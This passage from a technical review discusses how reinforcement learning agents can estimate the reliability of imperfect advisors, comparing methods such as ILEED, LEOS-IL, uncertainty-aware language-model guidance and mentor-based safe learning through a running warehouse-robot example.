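With five checks in the warehouse, the share is 51%. If the check in the fifth zone finds a wrong label and the other four find correct ones, the pooled estimate is 80%, and the compromise gives 39% for the fifth zone and 90% for the others. These are much closer to the truth than the separate estimates of 0% and 100%. Over all possible outcomes, the compromise has a mean squared error of 0.049, compared with 0.080 for separate estimates and 0.084 for the pooled one. With 100 checks the share rises to 95%, so the compromise hardly differs from separate estimates. The robot would need to know τ² and v to calculate the share exactly, and estimating them also takes checks.

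Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, prove a more general result of the same form. They study many devices, such as phones, that can either train one shared model or each train their own. For m devices with N observations in total, whose ideal models vary by R², the shared model's error is of order 1/N + R² and the separate models' error is of order m/N. No method can beat the shared model by more than a constant factor when R² is below the order of m/N, or beat separate models by more than a constant factor when R² is above it.

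Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a constant factor can still matter in practice. In the warehouse calculation, the compromise can remove up to half of the part of the better method's error that exceeds v/N, and the reduction is largest near the threshold. When nobody knows how much the devices differ, Chen and colleagues suggest training both kinds of model and keeping the one with the lower error on test data. Similarly, the robot could set aside some checks and see whether one accuracy or five predicts them better.

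### Letting similar states share evidence

Separate estimates for 400 states need so many checks because a check in one state doesn't change the estimate for any other. Beliaev and colleagues' expertise model, ILEED (Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators), avoids this by learning which states require the same skills.

ILEED learns from recordings of several demonstrators. It knows who made each recording but receives no rewards and no ratings of the demonstrators. A neural network supplies each state's list of skills, f(s), and ILEED also learns each demonstrator's list, ω. Beliaev and colleagues call these lists embeddings, and the sigmoid formula turns them into his expertise ρ(s). If π is the optimal policy and there are n actions, the probability that he takes action a is

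P(a) = ρ(s) π(a) + (1 − ρ(s)) / n

For continuous actions, a demonstrator with low expertise acts with more spread around the optimal actions. ILEED fits the policy and both sets of embeddings together to maximise the probability of the recorded actions. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, copies all demonstrators equally, which is equivalent to setting the expertise ρ to 1 everywhere.

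A table of accuracies for three demonstrators in 400 states would need 1,200 entries. With two skills, ILEED needs six numbers for the demonstrators, plus the weights of the network they share. If a demonstrator does badly in one state, the model lowers its estimate of his expertise in every state that needs the same skills.

Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three states, three actions and two demonstrators. The table shows the percentage of the time each policy takes each action.

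| State | Skills f(s) | Optimal | Demonstrator 1 | Demonstrator 2 | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 80 / 10 / 10 | 80 / 10 / 10 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 50 / 50 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 10 / 10 / 80 | 30 / 30 / 40 | 10 / 10 / 80 | 20 / 20 / 60 |

Behavioural cloning averages the demonstrators and gets states 1 and 3 wrong. ILEED can recover the optimal policy in all three states, with ω = (50, −1.79) for demonstrator 1 and (−1.79, 50) for demonstrator 2. In state 3, demonstrator 1's expertise is the sigmoid of −1.79, about 14%. He should therefore take the best action 0.14 × 80% + 0.86 × 33% ≈ 40% of the time, as he does. ILEED's solution also fits the recordings better than the averaged policy, with a log-likelihood of −0.807 per action compared with −0.865.

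### Three experiments without a gain from state-dependence

ILEED can also assign each demonstrator a single expertise level that applies in every state. Beliaev and colleagues used this simpler version in three of their four experiments because they found that state-dependence did not improve performance there. They do not report the state-dependent scores for these three, so state-dependence may have caused a small loss, or a small gain that they regarded as noise.

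The first used simulated navigation tasks, each with ten demonstrators. In a room with obstacles, where one demonstrator almost always acted well and nine acted almost at random, ILEED scored 0.91 and behavioural cloning 0.18. But in a task that required unlocking a door, with the same mix of demonstrators, ILEED scored 0.57, while a rival method that could practise in the environment scored 0.96. The demonstrators had the same expertise in every state, so there was no variation across states for a state-dependent model to capture.

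The other two used human data. In one, six people of varying skill each gave 50 demonstrations of controlling a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven combinations of demonstrators, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a strong version of behavioural cloning. With all 300 demonstrations, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time.

In the other, ILEED learned to play chess endgames with only kings and pawns, using games from a database of about ten million. It treated five groups of players, sorted by rating, as five demonstrators. It ranked the groups correctly without seeing the ratings, but its expertise estimates ranged only from 92.07% to 93.29%, and those for the top two groups were almost equal. By a chess program's evaluation, its moves lost an average of 3.27 pawns each, compared with 4.00 for behavioural cloning and 12.30 for random moves.

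On human data, it helped to model which demonstrators were better overall, but not how each one's skill varied by state. Each person may have been about equally good in every state they met, which is plausible when everyone does the same narrow task. Their skill may also have varied too little to estimate, as with the warehouse advisor with 83% and 78%. Or the model may have learned poor state embeddings and so missed real differences. No demonstrator was deliberately put in situations beyond their skill, so these results are stronger evidence against state-dependent models for ordinary variation in skill than for an advisor in an unfamiliar zone.

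### One expert per skill

In their fourth experiment, Beliaev and colleagues placed three simulated tasks in succession: unlocking a door, passing through a gap in a strip of lava, and crossing an empty room. Each of three demonstrators was expert in one task and, in the other two, acted well with probability β and at random otherwise. The researchers also tested one version of ILEED with a single expertise level per demonstrator, and another with state embeddings but no information about who made each recording. The table shows average scores, with a maximum of about 1.

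| Method | β = 0.01 | β = 0.20 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best demonstrator | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| ILEED, one level per demonstrator | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| ILEED, demonstrators not identified | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| ILEED, full model | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

At β = 0.01, the full model scored far higher than any demonstrator because it could combine their strengths. Using a single expertise level for each demonstrator hardly helped, since each was good at one task in three and so all three looked equally expert overall. State embeddings alone didn't help either, because a model that doesn't distinguish between the demonstrators can learn that good and bad actions are mixed together in the lava task, but not whose actions are good there.

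As the demonstrators became more even, the advantage disappeared. At β = 0.50, the best demonstrator scored 0.90 and ILEED scored 0.86. When all three demonstrators were experts in everything, the scores were 0.94 and 0.89. The version with one level per demonstrator also scored 0.89, and behavioural cloning scored 0.88, so most of this last gap seems to come from learning by imitation. The extra parameters for state-dependence did not measurably lower the score.

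The experiment suited the model unusually well because the tasks were easy to tell apart, the differences in skill were extreme, and the demonstrators erred at random, as ILEED assumes. The learned policy still often failed to unlock the door.

Training ILEED can also settle on a poor explanation of the recordings, so Beliaev and colleagues ran it from 20 random starting points in the navigation tasks and kept the run that made the recordings most probable. In a preliminary test in the room with obstacles, the chance of beating the average demonstrator rose from 37% with one run to 84% with 20. Larger differences in expertise between demonstrators also made learning easier. When average expertise was the same, the policy scored 0.86 with individual levels ranging from 5% to 95%, and 0.73 with levels ranging from 15% to 85%.

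### When a mediocre demonstrator looks like an expert

Without rewards, the same recordings can support different conclusions about a demonstrator's expertise. Suppose he enters an aisle from the north 80% of the time and from the south 20%. The optimal policy may be to always enter from the north, in which case he could be following it 60% of the time and choosing at random the other 40%, which would take him north half the time. But the optimal policy may be an 80:20 mixture, perhaps to spread the traffic, in which case he follows it perfectly. ILEED allows for mixed policies, and both explanations fit his choices equally well however long he is recorded.

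A second demonstrator may not settle the question. If she enters from the north 60% of the time, her expertise is 20% under the first explanation and 33% under the second. The first demonstrator is three times as expert as she is under both, so the robot learns who is better but not how good either of them is. If she entered from the north 95% of the time, her behavior would rule out the 80:20 mixture, because adding random actions to that mixture cannot strengthen its preference for north.

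Links between states can also remove the ambiguity. In the three-state example, the recordings from state 1 would fit just as well if the optimal policy always took the first action and the demonstrators' expertise there was 70% and 10%, instead of about 100% and 14%. State 3 allows the same alternative with the demonstrators reversed. But state 2 needs both skills, and its embedding is the sum of the other two states' embeddings. Under this alternative, the formula gives each demonstrator an expertise of 21% in state 2, so each would take the first action there at least 26% of the time. The alternative is ruled out because neither demonstrator ever takes that action in state 2.

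Beliaev and colleagues turn this into a condition for identifiability, meaning that only the true optimal policy gives the best possible fit. Every state's embedding must be a weighted sum of the embeddings of other states. It must also be impossible to divide every demonstrator's expertise in that state by the same number, other than 1, and offset this with similar changes in the linked states. The same numbers must work for every demonstrator, so each additional demonstrator makes it less likely that such offsetting changes exist.

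The proof assumes that the model already has the correct state embeddings and every demonstrator sometimes visits every state. ILEED has to learn the embeddings from the recordings, so the guarantee does not cover the method in practice. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that good embeddings are hard to learn when demonstrators leave parts of a task unexplored. They also have not tested whether the estimated expertise matches the true expertise in tasks where it varies by state.

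The condition also doesn't help when a demonstrator's errors are systematic. Suppose the warehouse advisor and his colleague both demonstrate aisle entrances in the fifth zone. He always enters from the north, which is wrong, and she enters from the south 95% of the time. If ILEED takes north as optimal, it fits all his choices perfectly and treats hers as random, for a log-likelihood of −0.69 per pair of choices. If it takes her policy as optimal, it has to treat his choices as random and still fits hers imperfectly, for −0.89. With equally many recordings from each, and nothing from other states to constrain their expertise, it would choose his incorrect policy because he is more consistent.

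A reward gives the robot evidence that does not depend on either demonstrator. After a few trips in each direction, it would find that entering from the north causes traffic jams. It could also use rewards to learn whether the 80:20 mixture or always entering from the north earns more.

### Demonstrators with mistaken goals

Two of ILEED's developers, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), have since tried to model systematic errors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, they assume that each demonstrator pursues the true reward plus a personal deviation from it. A precision parameter describes how reliably he picks the actions that look best to him. Their method, IRLEED, estimates the shared reward, the deviations and the precision together, and accounts for where actions lead. In this model, the warehouse advisor could be a precise demonstrator who wrongly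 values entering from the north.

ILEED and IRLEED both learned from fixed recordings of three demonstrators in Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing. When the demonstrators had mistaken goals but acted precisely, ILEED reached 85% of the best demonstrator's score and IRLEED reached 114%. When the demonstrators were also imprecise, ILEED reached 84% and IRLEED 134%. In the simpler Cartpole, with precise demonstrators, both methods reached 105%.

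IRLEED still cannot guarantee that it finds the true reward, because other combinations of shared reward and deviations can fit equally well. It could explain everyone's behaviour with no shared reward and a different goal for each person, so Beliaev and Pedarsani add a penalty for large deviations. The penalty favours whatever the demonstrators have in common, which works if their mistakes differ. The tests used random simulated deviations, generated separately for each demonstrator. If everyone in the warehouse wrongly preferred the north entrance, the penalty would make the method more likely to treat that preference as part of the true reward.

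### Scoring actions instead of people

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticise ILEED for treating poor behaviour as random noise and for depending on embeddings that can become badly biased when demonstrators visit different states. Their method, LEOS-IL, gives each demonstrator one overall expertise level and estimates the probability that each state-action pair came from the optimal policy. The agent then practises in the environment with these estimates as rewards.

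They tested it on simulated robots with six demonstrators that each mixed the actions of a fully trained policy with those of a half-trained one. The share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90% across demonstrators.

| Robot | Behavioural cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 305 |
| Walker2d | 308 | 440 | 3,959 |

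ILEED did about as well as behavioural cloning overall. But only LEOS-IL could practise, so the table does not isolate the effect of LEOS-IL's expertise model. In Swimmer, ILEED's best policy during training scored 345, more than LEOS-IL's final average, but without rewards there was no way to tell which of ILEED's policies to keep.

These tests confirm that small differences in expertise are harder to learn. When demonstrators' expertise ranged from 10% to 90%, LEOS-IL's estimates were off by less than half a percentage point. When it ranged only from 5% to 15%, they were off by about 3 to 13 points, depending on the robot.

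Without outside information, LEOS-IL can also label good actions as bad and bad actions as good, because it only sorts actions into two groups. Pan and colleagues have an expert check five of the labels, and they reverse every label if most of the five are wrong. In their tests, checking one label worked about as well as checking five. The reversal applies to the whole task, so it corrects labels that are swapped everywhere but not an error confined to one zone.

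*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a 2026 dissertation, raises the related problem that a single recording can contain good decisions in one phase and bad ones in another. It proposes a measure of quality that can change within a recording, based on how much a learner gained. The dissertation describes ILEED as assuming constant skill within each recording, but only the version with one expertise level per demonstrator makes that assumption.

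LEOS-IL's overall levels could lead it to choose the wrong action in the warehouse. The simulated demonstrators differed in how often they acted well, but not in where they did so. In the warehouse, the advisor is right 82% of the time overall and his colleague 67%, but she is the one who knows the way into the fifth zone. The method learns to favour actions typical of the better demonstrators, so it would probably favour entering that zone from the north, which is wrong.

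## Situations that are new to the advisor

Separate estimates for each zone help only once the robot has checked some of the advisor's labels there. On its first day in a new zone, it has checked none and has no experience of its own to compare with his advice. A state-dependent model can protect the robot at this point only if the advisor's accuracy falls in states that are new to him, the robot can tell when a state is beyond his competence, and it can lower its trust before his advice does any damage.

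An advisor's accuracy plausibly falls in new situations, but there is little direct evidence of this, and it may not fall as far as in the fifth zone, where the advisor misapplies an old rule. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that machine learning models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. This is a reason to worry about language models as advisors, but it doesn't show how far their accuracy would fall. Some experienced people do well in places they have never seen, and an agent that distrusts them there loses good advice.

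### New to the agent or new to the advisor

The weakest premise is that the robot can tell, since its own visit counts reveal nothing about what the advisor has met.

| Situation | New to the robot? | New to the advisor? | Whose judgement is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old zone, first day | Yes | No | The advisor's |
| Fifth zone, first day | Yes | Yes | Neither is good |
| Old zone, after a month | No | No | Both are good |
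| Fifth zone, after a month | No | Yes | The robot's |

On the first day, a robot that tracks only where it has been itself can't tell the old zone from the fifth zone. If it asks for help wherever it lacks experience, it gets good advice in the old zone and bad advice in the fifth. MA-TLQL's vote has this weakness, and so does the agent that Plaut and colleagues designed in 2025, because they define a situation as unfamiliar when it is not similar to any of the agent's own experiences.

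An agent's uncertainty may not even show where it needs advice. Shihab and colleagues point out that an agent needs no advice in a new state if every plausible estimate favours the same action, but may need it in a familiar state if a small change in the estimates would alter its choice. In their BabyAI experiments, an agent that asked a language model whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold did worse than one that never asked. This is only weak evidence against using uncertainty, because the agent's uncertainty passed the threshold in almost every state it visited.

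A state can also become new to the advisor after he has mastered it. If the company moves the loading doors in one of the four old zones, his rule about entering from the north may suddenly stop working there. The robot's data would still indicate that the zone is familiar, based on visit counts, and that the advisor is excellent, based on his past labels.

### Trust before the first check

Until the robot has checked a label in the fifth zone, its estimate of the advisor's accuracy there depends entirely on its prior, the belief it starts with. Suppose it has checked 100 of his labels in the old zones and found 95 correct. A common way to represent uncertainty about an accuracy is the Beta distribution. In its uniform version, every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, and the estimate after some checks is

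(correct checks + 1) / (all checks + 2)

The robot has to decide how much its old checks count in the new zone, where the advisor's true accuracy is 30%. If they count in full, the robot's first estimate of that accuracy is 96/102, or 94%. If each counts as a tenth of a check, the estimate is (9.5 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 87.5%. If the robot ignores them, it starts at 50%.

The table shows how quickly each choice improves the estimate if exactly the expected proportion of labels are correct. The last column covers the case where the advisor instead knows the new zone as well as the old ones.

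| Weight of the old checks | First estimate | Checks to fall below 50% if he is 30% accurate | Checks to rise above 90% if he is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94% | 226 | 0 |
| One tenth | 87.5% | 23 | 7 |
| None | 50% | 1 | 17 |

With full weight, the robot would receive about 158 wrong labels out of 226 before it stopped counting "right" in an action's favour. Even with the estimate of 87.5%, Advise would make the robot 99.7% sure of a wrong action after three mistaken "right" labels. Only the fresh start protects the robot from the first label, because it makes the robot ignore the advisor.

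Starting fresh in each new zone delays the robot's trust in a good advisor. If he is 95% accurate, the robot needs about 17 checks per zone before it trusts him as much as he deserves. With luck it needs fewer, since the estimate of his accuracy passes 90% if his first nine labels are all correct, which happens 63% of the time. But luck can also make a poor advisor look good. If he is 30% accurate and his first label happens to be correct, the estimate rises to 67%.

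The robot cannot use its experience in the old zones to choose the weight. The right compromise between pooled and separate estimates depends on how much the advisor's accuracy varies between zones, and the advisor is equally good in all four zones the robot has seen. A robot that estimated the variation from those zones would find none and count its old checks in full, which is the worst choice for the fifth zone.

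A designer who expects this kind of failure can do better. Suppose she assumes that the advisor is lost in one new zone out of ten, where he is 30% accurate, and that he is 95% accurate in the others. The robot's first estimate of his accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%, so it still accepts the first label. If that label is wrong, the probability that he is lost rises from 10% to 61% and the estimate falls to 55%. A second wrong label lowers it to 33%. If the first label is correct instead, the estimate rises to 93%. The robot reacts quickly in either direction because the designer has included a lost advisor's accuracy in its model.

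The same problem can occur within a single zone. Suppose the loading doors move in a zone where the robot has checked 100 labels and found 95 correct, and the advisor's accuracy there drops to 30%. The robot's separate estimate for that zone starts at 94% and takes 226 more checks to fall below one half. Dividing the warehouse into zones doesn't help, because the old evidence comes from the right zone but is out of date.

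The robot could ask the advisor to judge recorded moves whose results it already knows, instead of learning from its own mistakes. This might reveal his error before the robot relies on his advice for a new move, but only in a zone where another robot has worked, since there are no recordings from a zone that no robot has entered.

### Distance from what the advisor knows

The robot would not have to wait for checks if it had some sign that the advisor was ignorant. One possible sign is the distance between the current state and the states the advisor knows. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) uses distance to decide how much an agent should rely on each piece of advice.

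Dagenais and David represent advice in subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. The three add up to 1. The opinion also has a base rate a, the probability assumed without any evidence, and its overall probability is b + a × u. They argue that ordinary probability cannot express ignorance, because an advisor who knows nothing has to answer 50%, the same as one who has good reason to think the chances are even.

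The example is a frozen lake of 4 × 4 squares, which a vehicle has to cross without falling into a hole. An advisor in the bottom-left corner rates some of the squares from −2 (bad) to +2 (good). His uncertainty about a square is its distance from him divided by 6, the distance to the opposite corner. Before training, the agent chooses each of the four directions with a probability of 25%. The table shows how his advice changes the probability of moving to a rated square from the square next to it, before the four probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%.

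| Rated square | Rating | Distance | Uncertainty | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer hole | −2 | 3 | 0.50 | 14% |
| Farther hole | −2 | 5 | 0.83 | 22% |
| Far corner, near holes | −1 | 6 | 1.00 | 25% |
| Goal | +2 | 3 | 0.50 | 40% |

The rule for combining the advice with the agent's policy is simpler than it looks. The method gives the policy itself no uncertainty, so the advice multiplies the odds of a move by (b + u)/(d + u). For a rating of −2, where b = 0 and d = 1 − u, this is just u. Since a "wrong" label in Advise multiplies the odds by (1 − C)/C, a rating of −2 has the same effect as one "wrong" label from an advisor with accuracy

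C = 1 / (1 + u)

The warning about the nearer hole therefore counts as if the advisor were 67% accurate, the warning about the farther hole as if he were 55% accurate, and a warning from the greatest distance as if he were guessing. The method is thus a form of c(s) in which the designer derives accuracy from distance instead of learning it from errors. It also means that an ordinary probability could serve the same purpose here. A neutral rating leaves the odds unchanged whether the advisor is fully certain or fully ignorant.

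The implied accuracy never falls below 50%, so the robot would never reverse the advisor's labels. But if the fifth zone were at the greatest distance, the robot would ignore all his labels there without checking any of them. That would be much better than an estimate of 94%. At the other extreme, a rating of −2 with no uncertainty reduces the probability of a move to zero, so a mistaken warning about a square right beside the advisor could block the correct route.

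Dagenais and David tested the method on a 12 × 12 lake in which a fifth of the squares were holes. The advice came from a program with full knowledge of the lake, from one person, or from two people who each knew part of it. They report that advice improved learning even when it was uncertain. They calculated uncertainty from distance only for the pairs of people. For the program and the single person, they set it to one of five levels between 0 and 0.8. The people also rated holes and the goal much as the program did. The experiments therefore show that good advice is still useful when it is discounted for uncertainty, but they do not test an advisor who is confident but wrong about a hole.

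If a model estimates an advisor's competence from distance, its estimates depend on which distance the designer measures. A zone might be next door to the advisor's office and still be unfamiliar to him. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) use such guidance to find sequences of changes to software design models, and they distinguish two kinds of expertise. One advisor may be surer of what is close to him, while another may be good at recognising holes but not goals. Distance across the lake can represent the first kind of expertise but not the second.

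For the warehouse, a better measure would be how far a state is from those the advisor has worked in. This requires a record of his work, such as a list of the zones on his past shifts, which would serve the same purpose as the counts that Torrey and Taylor's teacher program kept. His past labels are a poor substitute because he labels as freely in the fifth zone as anywhere else.

The distance also has to reflect whatever makes the new zone different. If the robot describes an aisle entrance only by its width and traffic, an entrance in the fifth zone may look identical to hundreds that the advisor has handled. The description would have to include the position of the loading doors to distinguish them, but a designer who knew that the doors mattered could have told the robot which end to use.

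### Disagreement and stated certainty

When a program gives different answers to the same question, that can be a sign that it is uncertain. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024) apply this idea to BERT, a small language model by current standards. They first trained it on the choices of a program that knew the best action in a grid where an agent has to find a key and unlock a door. BERT reached 90% accuracy on a larger grid and 93% on a smaller one.

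When the agent asks for advice, the system runs the model several times, each time with a random 10% of its neurons switched off. This technique is Monte Carlo dropout. Each run gives a probability for every action, and the system averages them. It then calculates the entropy H of the average, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, which has to lie between 0 and 1 here. The agent acts on a mixture of the model's advice and its own policy:

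P = (1 − H) × P_model + H × P_agent

Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and entropy H is measured in bits. If the model's average is 80% left and 20% right, H is 0.72, so the agent's own policy gets 72% of the weight. If the average is 99% left and 1% right, H is 0.08 and the agent's policy gets 8%. The influence of the advice can therefore change at every step.

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison report that this agent learned better than both an agent without guidance and one that relied on a single run of the model. They also found that entropy tended to be higher when the model was wrong. But they trained the model separately for each size of grid, so its high accuracy was in the kind of situation it had trained on. The experiment doesn't show whether entropy would rise in a situation unlike its training. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison also warn that low uncertainty does not guarantee a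 reliable answer.

A confident mistake is especially harmful under this formula because the weight depends only on the model. Suppose the model learned from the warehouse advisor and recommends the north entrance in the fifth zone with 99% probability. Even after the robot has learned from its rewards always to enter from the south, it would do so only 0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 100% ≈ 9% of the time. In a state where the model was undecided, the same mixture would let the robot quickly start acting on what it had learned itself. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison also tried reducing the weight steadily to zero over training, which performed worse in their tests but would eventually stop such a mistake from affecting the robot's choices.

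Asking a language model the same question repeatedly doesn't necessarily show that its answer is wrong either. Shihab and colleagues note that repeated calls with the same prompt tend to produce the same error, and that a language model's confidence is often only weakly related to its accuracy. Like the classifier confidence in CHAT, agreement between answers measures the advisor's consistency.

A person can also say how sure he is. Dagenais and David calculate uncertainty automatically, partly because people may find it hard to put a number on their own. Simple answers such as "sure" and "unsure" avoid that difficulty, and the robot can check how well they predict his accuracy. Suppose the advisor is sure of 90% of his labels in the old zones, and that 98% of those labels are correct, compared with 68% of the rest. His overall accuracy is then his usual 95%, and the robot learns that his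 labels are more reliable when he is sure.

In the fifth zone, the advisor has no doubt that robots should enter from the north, and he says he is sure. The robot therefore treats his label as 98% accurate, a worse estimate than the 95% it would have assumed without asking. If he had been guessing, he might have said "unsure", and the robot would have discounted his label at once. Asking the advisor how sure he is therefore protects the robot only from ignorance he is aware of. Slow answers and puzzled expressions, which Scherf and colleagues studied as signs of uncertainty, have the same limit, because someone who applies a familiar rule in the wrong place has no reason to hesitate.

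### When mistakes cannot be undone

Two wrong labels may be enough to correct a well-chosen prior, but even one can do permanent damage if it sends the robot off the edge of a loading dock. When a mistake is permanent, an agent cannot learn whom to trust by following advice and seeing what happens. Plaut and colleagues (2025) call the underlying difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in its experience distinguishes them.

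One response is to refuse any advice that the agent cannot verify. In Shihab and colleagues' controller, an advised action passes a safety test only if its lowest plausible value is within a small margin of the highest plausible value of any action. Suppose the robot knows only that values in the fifth zone lie between 0 and 10. Every action then has a lowest plausible value of 0 and a highest of 10, so the robot rejects good and bad advice alike unless the margin is 10 or more. Shihab and colleagues met a similar problem when they required a formal guarantee that a question was worth asking, because the margin for error was so wide that the agent never asked anything. The version that improved learning used a narrower margin for error without that guarantee.

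Another response is to rely on an advisor the designers already trust, usually called a mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) prove that an agent can become safe and self-sufficient while asking a mentor less and less often. The 2025 paper extends such results to agents that must also earn reward, and describes an earlier result by Kosoy (2019) that relies on stronger assumptions about the mentor.

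| Work | Assumption about the mentor | Guarantee | If he is unreliable in unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | His policy is on a list of candidates, which can be infinite | The agent probably never causes an unprecedented event by its own choice | Still holds, but he may cause the event when the agent defers to him |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | His policy is fixed, learnable and carries over between similar states | The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches his | Still holds, but his own chance may be close to zero |
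| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Similar to 2024 | The agent's average reward approaches his | Still holds, but his own reward may be poor |
| Kosoy, 2019 | He takes only safe actions and sometimes the best one | The agent's reward approaches the best possible | Lost, if he ever takes an unsafe action |

Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps many models of the world and assigns each a probability. It considers the most probable ones, adding models until they cover a share β of the total probability (such as 95%), and chooses the policy whose worst-case result across them is best. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's expected result under those two models is sufficiently higher than the agent's own worst-case estimate. It also defers if that estimate is zero for every policy.

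The safety proof uses a model that matches the real world until some event happens for the first time, after which all rewards are zero. As long as the event hasn't happened, no observation can contradict this model. If β is close enough to 1, the model stays among those the agent considers, so the agent avoids causing the event. The designers need not know how to define the event, provided that it is simple enough for the agent's models to represent. The probability that the agent never causes it by its own choice is at least

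1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives the true model, and c is how probable the model with the zero rewards is relative to the true one. If c × w is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 gives a guarantee of 99%, while a β of 0.99 guarantees nothing.

The proof doesn't cover steps where the mentor chooses the action, so Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent will probably avoid a catastrophe only if "we trust the mentor not to cause this catastrophe". This condition matters greatly in the fifth zone. If the robot can't rule out disaster for any action there, its worst-case estimate is zero and it hands control to a man who will drive into oncoming traffic.

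Pessimism can also keep the robot from correcting the advisor. A corollary of the same theorem shows that, as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, if such actions are simple enough to identify. The advisor would never enter an aisle from the south, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot would probably never do so either, even in the fifth zone. The robot can still improve on the advisor where he sometimes acts well. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor chooses heads or tails at random, although heads earns twice as much. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

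Cohen and Hutter see an advantage in letting a mentor act instead of asking him to watch for danger. He may not recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, even though he would never take those actions himself. This advantage depends on the danger lying outside his habits, but in the fifth zone his habitual actions are themselves dangerous.

Their agent requires too much computation except with very simple models. The 2024 algorithm by Plaut and colleagues needs only a measure of distance between situations and a known set of policies that includes the mentor's. It maintains weights on those policies and usually follows one that fits his past answers. Before acting, it looks for the nearest situation in which he recommended the proposed action. If that situation is too far away, it asks him what to do. The agent never sees how dangerous an action was, so it learns only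 from his answers.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this cannot work in general, even with a mentor who always avoids catastrophe. They divide the possible situations into many small sections, where the mentor's answer in one can't be predicted from his answers in the others. An agent that asks about only a vanishing share of situations has to guess in most sections and will almost certainly cause a catastrophe over time. Their positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to come from a set simple enough that an agent could learn the policy if mistakes were harmless.

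Even then, learning can be slow. The bounds depend on the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, logarithms and smaller powers of the number of steps, with one feature an agent would ask the mentor on 10% of a million steps, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe would be about 1 percentage point below the mentor's. With ten features, it would ask on 72% of the steps and the gap would be about 52 points. These are upper bounds, so an agent may do better in practice.

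The algorithm also relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If x and x′ are two situations, π(x) is the mentor's action in x, and μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, then

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a constant. In other words, using his answer from a similar situation is almost as safe as using his answer for the current one. This does not require either answer to be safe. The warehouse advisor recommends the north entrance everywhere, so the left side is zero for any two aisle entrances and he satisfies the assumption perfectly. The robot might not ask him in the fifth zone because the entrances look familiar, and if it did ask, he would tell it to enter from the north.

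The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it holds even when the situation is new to the mentor. If each entry from the north has a 1% chance of a fatal crash, the mentor's chance of surviving 100 entries is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Regret is the gap between the agent's result and the mentor's, so a robot that matches the mentor exactly has no regret, even though it has a 63% chance of crashing within 100 entries.

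The 2025 paper uses a stricter comparison than much of the earlier work on regret. That work judges an agent only from the states it has reached, so an agent that has entered Hell can count as successful because nothing it does there makes any difference. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each follow its own path. The regret of a robot that gets stuck in the fifth zone therefore includes all the reward the mentor would have gone on to earn. But if the mentor would have got stuck in the same place, this comparison also shows no loss.

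According to the 2025 paper, Kosoy's stronger guarantee also requires a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the world. Under those conditions, an agent can outperform an imperfect mentor because the mentor never does anything unsafe and sometimes takes the best action. The warehouse advisor, by contrast, acts unsafely and never takes the best action in the fifth zone, because he always enters it from the north.

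In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues write that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. For the warehouse, that would mean keeping the robot out of the fifth zone until someone who knows that zone can supervise.
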